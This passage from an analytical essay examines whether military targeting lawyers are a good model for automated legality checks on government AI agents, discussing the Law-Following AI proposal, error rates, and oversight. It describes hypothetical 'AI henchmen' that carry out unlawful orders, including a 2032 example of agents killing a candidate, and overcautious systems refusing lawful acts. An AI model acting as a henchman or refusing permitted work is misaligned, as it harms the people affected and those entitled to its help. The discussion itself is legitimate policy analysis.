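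An army that has such a tool may be legally required to use it. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the legal standard, because attackers must take all the precautions that are feasible for them. If checking for a school takes ten seconds, a commander can hardly call the check impracticable. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report a broader claim by supporters of military AI, that it promises more accurate operations and better compliance with the law. An officer told *The Economist* that these tools tend to identify civilian objects better than a harried analyst does. He may well be right, but his comparison is little evidence of how the tools would do against an analyst with enough time.

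### Bad intelligence, over-reliance and thresholds

If a program checks legality using the same file as the lawyer, mistakes in the file affect both checks. Suppose that 12 of the 20 unlawful strikes in the example appear lawful only because the file is wrong, perhaps because it doesn't show that families have moved into a former headquarters. The program can't flag those 12. It catches about seven of the other eight, so about 13 unlawful strikes go ahead instead of two.

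An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left a building and families had moved in. The military rechecked its targets, but not often enough. Outdated information may also explain the strike on a girls' school at Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 175 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had found the strike to be a targeting mistake during an attack on a nearby naval base. An official told the newspaper that the school's site had once belonged to the base.

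If outdated information was the cause at Minab, a simple program that rejected targets nobody had checked recently might have helped. A more ambitious program would compare each target with sources the planners had not used, such as a current map of schools. But people have to keep those sources up to date, and the team at Central Command that did such work was down to a third of its earlier size. One official told The Economist that the more the team did during planning, "the less we have to worry about Minabs".

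In *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), Craig Jones says that AI multiplies errors "by orders of magnitude". He gives no measurement, but the number of mistakes can rise even if the error rate falls. A European general told The Economist that his forces were going from ten targets a day to 300. If their error rate fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, they would go from one mistake every two days to three a day. A legality check would reduce that number only if commanders did not use the time it saved to attack more targets.

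People may also stop thinking once a program has given its answer. David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London, calls this "cognitive off-loading" in Booth and Milmo's report. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate each target from a list of 37,000. The soldiers were validating targets, not doing legal review, but a lawyer given 20 seconds could do little more than accept the program's answer.

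One remedy is to have the program issue warnings but never approvals, so that the commander still needs a person's opinion. Busy staff would soon treat the absence of a warning as approval, however, which limits the benefit. An armed force could also ask lawyers to write down their own view of some files before they see the program's output, or plant files with known errors and count how many the lawyers catch. Both measures would take time, but they would show whether the lawyers were still doing any checking. Commanders have their own reason to want these measures because, as ABC17 News points out, they remain responsible for limiting civilian harm whatever technology they use.

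Shoker and Dorsey's other objection is that software turns a judgement that depends on context into a number, which then guides the commander's decision. One reply is that armed forces did this long before AI. The American casualty threshold and the factor of 0.25 in the collateral damage estimate both stand in for judgements. Code at least makes such choices visible, and a government that had to enter a figure for acceptable civilian deaths would have to decide who chose it. Deeks hopes for this kind of clarity.

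The reply works only if people outside the targeting cell can see the figure, but the edition of the American instruction that dropped the casualty threshold is classified. A program can also apply a number 1,000 times a day more easily than a colonel can make that many judgements, so a bad number does more damage. Applying the same rule every time is an advantage when checking no-strike lists, approval levels and the age of images. For proportionality, a program could show the expected deaths and the less harmful alternatives but require the commander and the lawyer to write the conclusion themselves.

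## How far the military lawyer is a model for automated legality checks on officials

Some legal scholars want AI systems that work for governments to refuse unlawful orders. A related idea is to have software check each official act before it takes effect. A targeting lawyer already does a similar job, reviewing each strike before it happens, often in minutes, from inside the organisation that wants to carry it out.

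Other legal checks on officials share only some of these features. A judge considering a search warrant also reviews a particular case before officials act, but sits outside the police. Auditors mostly review spending after it has happened. Lawyers in civilian departments work inside the organisation, but much of their advice concerns policies and regulations rather than single acts. The targeting lawyer is therefore probably the closest human precedent for an automated legality check. It may still be a misleading one, because much of the lawyer's usefulness comes from being a person with a rank, a licence and senior colleagues.

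### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. It defines agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent would be loyal to its user within legal limits. Its opposite is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do the user more harm than good.

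O'Keefe and colleagues give an example set in 2032, in which a president who is behind in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have had a duty to disobey the order. An aspiring dictator today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that AI agents willing to follow illegal orders would remove this safeguard.

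In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe agents that would read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, unlike Arkin's governor, which needed each rule in code. The agents would mainly have to follow core constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the law on compensation for harm), and might sometimes be allowed to take a legal risk. Before serving in a sensitive government post, an agent would have to reach a minimum score in a test of whether it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call such verification essential before governments entrust agents with power.

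The human precedents in O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal are soldiers, who must disobey some unlawful orders; civil servants, whose right to refuse is unclear; and company directors. The comparison with targeting lawyers is a separate argument, and it fits only part of the proposal. An agent that carries out orders but refuses unlawful ones is more like a gunship crew than a lawyer at headquarters. The lawyer's nearest equivalent is a specialist "AI lawyer" that would advise other agents at machine speed, an idea O'Keefe and colleagues mention only briefly.

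This difference makes it riskier to copy the American rule that lawyers only advise. When a commander ignores his lawyer, the crew must still refuse an order they know to be clearly unlawful. If an armed force replaced the crew with henchmen and kept the legality check advisory, nobody would be left to refuse the order after a commander ignored the advice.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records their criticisms. Several participants worried that giving legal duties to software would draw attention away from the companies that build it. Others thought that duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing on whether an AI agent broke the law might require a lawyer, an appeal and recognised defences. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues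 accept that some rights may be necessary.

Participants also asked how an AI agent should interpret the law. A textualist follows a statute's words and a purposivist follows its aim, so they can reach opposite answers about the same act. But few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials. The case for law-following AI is therefore stronger in government than in business, where some participants thought liability might be enough.

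The proceedings include a case study on autonomous weapons, which covers the difficulty of turning proportionality into formal rules but does not mention military legal advisers. It does describe another legal check already in use, the weapons review, in which states must assess whether a new weapon is lawful before they deploy it, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The test that O'Keefe and colleagues propose for AI agents resembles this review, whereas an automated check on each act resembles the targeting lawyer's work. Armed forces need both, since soldiers can use a lawful weapon unlawfully. By the same reasoning, an agent that has passed its test would still need checks on its later actions.

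### Human control first

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the company's own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the development of models from 2027. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

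Human control and law-following are compatible in many cases. A model can refuse to draft an unlawful order and still let its operators switch it off. The two principles conflict when an official responds to a refusal by changing the model's instructions or replacing it with a more obedient model. If human control comes first, an official with the right authority may do this, whereas putting obedience to the law first requires some safeguard to stop him.

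The American rule leaves the decision to the commander, while Israel's binding legal opinions and a coalition member's veto, or "red card," let someone else stop him. In each case, a human makes the final decision. A government could copy this by making the software's refusal stand until a senior official outside the requesting office overruled it in writing. People could then correct the program's mistakes, but the official who wanted the act could not overrule it alone.

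### Lawyer and software compared

| | Targeting lawyer | Software | Does the precedent carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Depends on the staff's file but can question the people behind it | Can search more records, but only those it has access to | Mostly, because a bad file defeats both |
| Speed | Seconds to hours, one case at a time | Seconds, with many cases at once | Partly, because people must still deal with the flags |
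| Authority | National rules range from advice to a veto | Its owner can choose from the same range | Yes |
| Ability to refuse | Can decline to sign and call a senior lawyer | Can refuse until somebody changes or replaces it | Partly |
| Personal liability | Can face discipline or prosecution | None | No |
| Trust | Grows through shared work | Should depend on tested accuracy | Only a little |
| Independence | Some legal protection, but a career at stake | No career, but an owner and a supplier | Partly |
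| Who can rewrite the standard | Senior lawyers and officials, through many people who must apply it | Whoever controls the next update | Poorly |

Software could search more sources than any lawyer has time to read, but much of a lawyer's value comes from asking unplanned questions. At Uruzgan, Captain Cowan asked how far the convoy was from the troops, and the answer undermined the case for a strike. A programmer could require that measurement for every convoy, but would have to think of it beforehand. A language model could generate the question during the review, but somebody would still have to answer it.

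O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to consult human lawyers in some cases, but warn that doing so for every legal question would make the agents far less efficient. The lawyer with the table tennis paddle in Baghdad worked similarly, because the staff had already set criteria for familiar kinds of target. Software is well suited to such cases, provided it can also recognise unfamiliar ones and pass them to a human lawyer.

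A lawyer who refuses can also take the matter up the technical chain. If only the requesting official sees the software's refusal, he can ignore it or try again with a different description of the facts. The software could copy the technical chain by sending every refusal, with the original request, to a lawyer outside the official's office.

Replacing a strict program with a lenient one may also attract less notice than removing a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several defences. Government computers could use chips that run only certified agents, and certified agents could refuse to deal with uncertified ones. Courts could set aside orders that came from AI henchmen, much as they already set aside unlawful decisions by government agencies. Court review is the most familiar of these defences and probably the easiest to adopt, but it would come too late for anyone killed in a strike.

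Trust is harder to transfer to software. Commanders learn over months whether a lawyer understands the work and gives sound advice. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues note that people find legal AI more helpful and trustworthy when it uses empathetic language, and suggest that an agent might use such language to calm a user when it refuses a request. That could make refusals easier to accept, but a sympathetic tone is no evidence that the legal answer is right. The lesson of "Dr. No" still applies, because officials will avoid a program that often objects without good reason, just as they avoid such a lawyer.

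### Who can rewrite the standard

Software does not depend on a commander for promotion, but its supplier may want to keep a government contract, and a department that finds the software too strict could ask for a looser version. An update could then change the answer in every office overnight. Senior officials can put pressure on human lawyers too, but a new reading of the law still has to pass through many judge advocates, who may question it or object in writing.

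*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that machines, when they operate properly, "are embodiments of law". An automated legality check would embody whatever rules its latest update contained, whether or not they matched the statute.

O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this danger and leave much of it for later research. They ask whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to refuse an order that the president or the Office of Legal Counsel had interpreted as lawful, or whether this would intrude on the president's authority.

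In the 2025 boat strikes, a program that had to accept the Office's reported conclusion about an armed conflict with drug cartels would have started from the same disputed premise for every boat, however carefully it checked the rest. If the program could reject that conclusion, its own reading, or its supplier's, would have overridden that of the government's lawyers. Neither option is attractive, and human judge advocates face the same choice, but they can at least disagree with one another.

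Courts could settle some of these questions. One option is for agents to predict how a court would rule, assuming no bribery, hidden evidence or presidential pardon, and act accordingly. This would tie them to a human authority, but many rules that bind the executive are unlikely to reach a court. Targeting is difficult because judges have decided few hard cases on proportionality.

Where courts do rule, a single judge might change the behaviour of every agent in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. A similar safeguard would make sense for software updates. A body outside the department could approve each change to the legal rules, publish it where secrecy allowed, and keep the old version so that investigators could see which acts the change had permitted.

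### Warnings, referrals and blocks

An invented example shows why it matters whether software advises or has a veto. A department puts 10,000 requests through a checker, and 1 per cent of them are unlawful. The checker catches 95 per cent of the unlawful requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful ones:

**Unlawful requests flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95**

**Lawful requests flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495**

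**Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 0.16, or 16 per cent**

The checker is right on 95 per cent of requests, but about five in every six of its flags are wrong because lawful requests far outnumber unlawful ones. The practical effect depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose officials heed one warning in five, whether or not it is right, and a human lawyer who reviews a flagged request judges it correctly four times in five.

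| Response to a flag | Unlawful acts stopped | Unlawful acts that go ahead | Lawful acts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the official can dismiss | 19 | 81 | 99 |
| Referral to a human lawyer | 76 | 24 | 99 |
| Hard block | 95 | 5 | 495 |

Warnings are easy to issue, and they leave a record that investigators can use later. But officials who see mostly false alarms will learn to dismiss them, and an official who intends to break the law will ignore even correct warnings. Warnings can help an official who has made an honest mistake, but they would not have stopped the president in the 2032 example.

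In the table, referral stops as many lawful acts as the warning but four times as many unlawful ones. It also delays the 495 flagged requests that are lawful while a lawyer reads them. At 20 minutes each, reading the 590 flagged files would take about 197 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 10,000. Referral is the arrangement closest to the targeting cell, and it works only if the department employs enough lawyers and the act can wait.

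The hard block stops 19 more unlawful acts than referral does, but also 396 more lawful ones. It is the better choice only if allowing one unlawful act does more harm than stopping about 21 lawful acts:

**396 ÷ 19 = 20.8**

Wrongly refusing a lawful attack may be acceptable when nobody urgently needs the target destroyed, but it may be far too harmful when troops are under fire. The case study in the workshop proceedings warns that an overcautious autonomous weapon could refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger allies who were relying on it. In a benefits office, an overcautious check would deny people money they were entitled to.

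The false alarms may also affect some groups more than others. In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned from its training that men commit more violent crimes than women. It might then refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman. An overall error rate of 5 per cent would not reveal this, so testers would need to compare the rates for different groups.

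A checker's flags are more reliable when a larger share of the requests it examines is unlawful. If 10 per cent of the requests were unlawful, the same checker would flag 950 unlawful and 450 lawful ones, and 68 per cent of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would also help, making about two thirds of the flags right with the original 1 per cent of unlawful requests.

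A hard block therefore best suits narrow rules that software can apply almost without error, such as those based on the no-strike list. Uncertain questions, including most close calls on proportionality, should go to a lawyer if there is time. If there isn't, a warning may be all the software can usefully give.

### War and the rest of government

Military lawyers apply a fairly compact set of rules that their armed forces also teach to commanders, and many of the lawyers took the same courses. Civilian officials work under a much wider range of laws, which vary between states and countries. According to the workshop proceedings, tests of legal AI depend on the jurisdiction, so a good score in one place may be weak evidence of performance in another.

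But the law of war is less settled than this objection implies, as the disputes over proportionality and bomb-makers show. Some civilian rules, such as the pension age, are much clearer. Civilian officials also usually have more time, and an appeal can often correct a wrongly refused payment. An automated check could therefore be safer in a pension office than in a targeting cell, even though its closest human precedent is the military lawyer.

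Civilian law raises another difficulty, because it contains many rules that nobody expects officials to enforce in full. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. According to research cited in the proceedings, if automatic monitoring replaced selective enforcement of European data protection law, rarely enforced rules could suddenly have serious effects that legislators never intended. A department would have to decide which breaches justified stopping an official's work, and it would need legal authority to make that decision.

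Checking acts one at a time can also miss harm that comes from their number. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate when AI systems act with superhuman speed or scale. Suppose that a tax office has legal grounds to audit each of 5,000 people, all of them critics of the government. A checker that looked at each audit separately could approve them all without detecting that the office had chosen these people for their politics. Someone also has to review the audits as a group. The same is true of strikes that a targeting lawyer reviews one by one, since a campaign of individually lawful strikes may kill more civilians than anyone intended.

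The most serious difference is that a lawyer is an accountable officer, unlike software. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, points out that O'Keefe and colleagues base it on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. That law assumes an agent has an independent duty to obey the law and is accountable for breaking it. Designers can try to build obedience into a program, but nobody can make it pay damages or send it to prison.

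O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden forges a doctor's note ordering the pharmacist to withhold it. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, but if the warden is an AI system, there may be nobody to sue, because the software is not a legal person, the staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. An automated legality check that relied on the forged note would probably have approved the order.

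Since software does not fear punishment, their main answer is to prevent violations by having designers make it follow the law. They also suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by AI henchmen under its control. This would help compensate victims without pretending to punish a program, but it would not identify the person who should have prevented the mistake.

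In targeting, this gap is smaller while the software only advises, because the American commander already answers for the strike. The gap grows if the software replaces the commander or the crew, or if they use its clearance as an excuse not to think. An armed force could require a named senior lawyer to approve each version of the program and to answer for its legal rules as he would for his own written advice. Answering for thousands of reviews he had never seen would give him a strong reason to demand thorough tests and to reject any update he did not understand.
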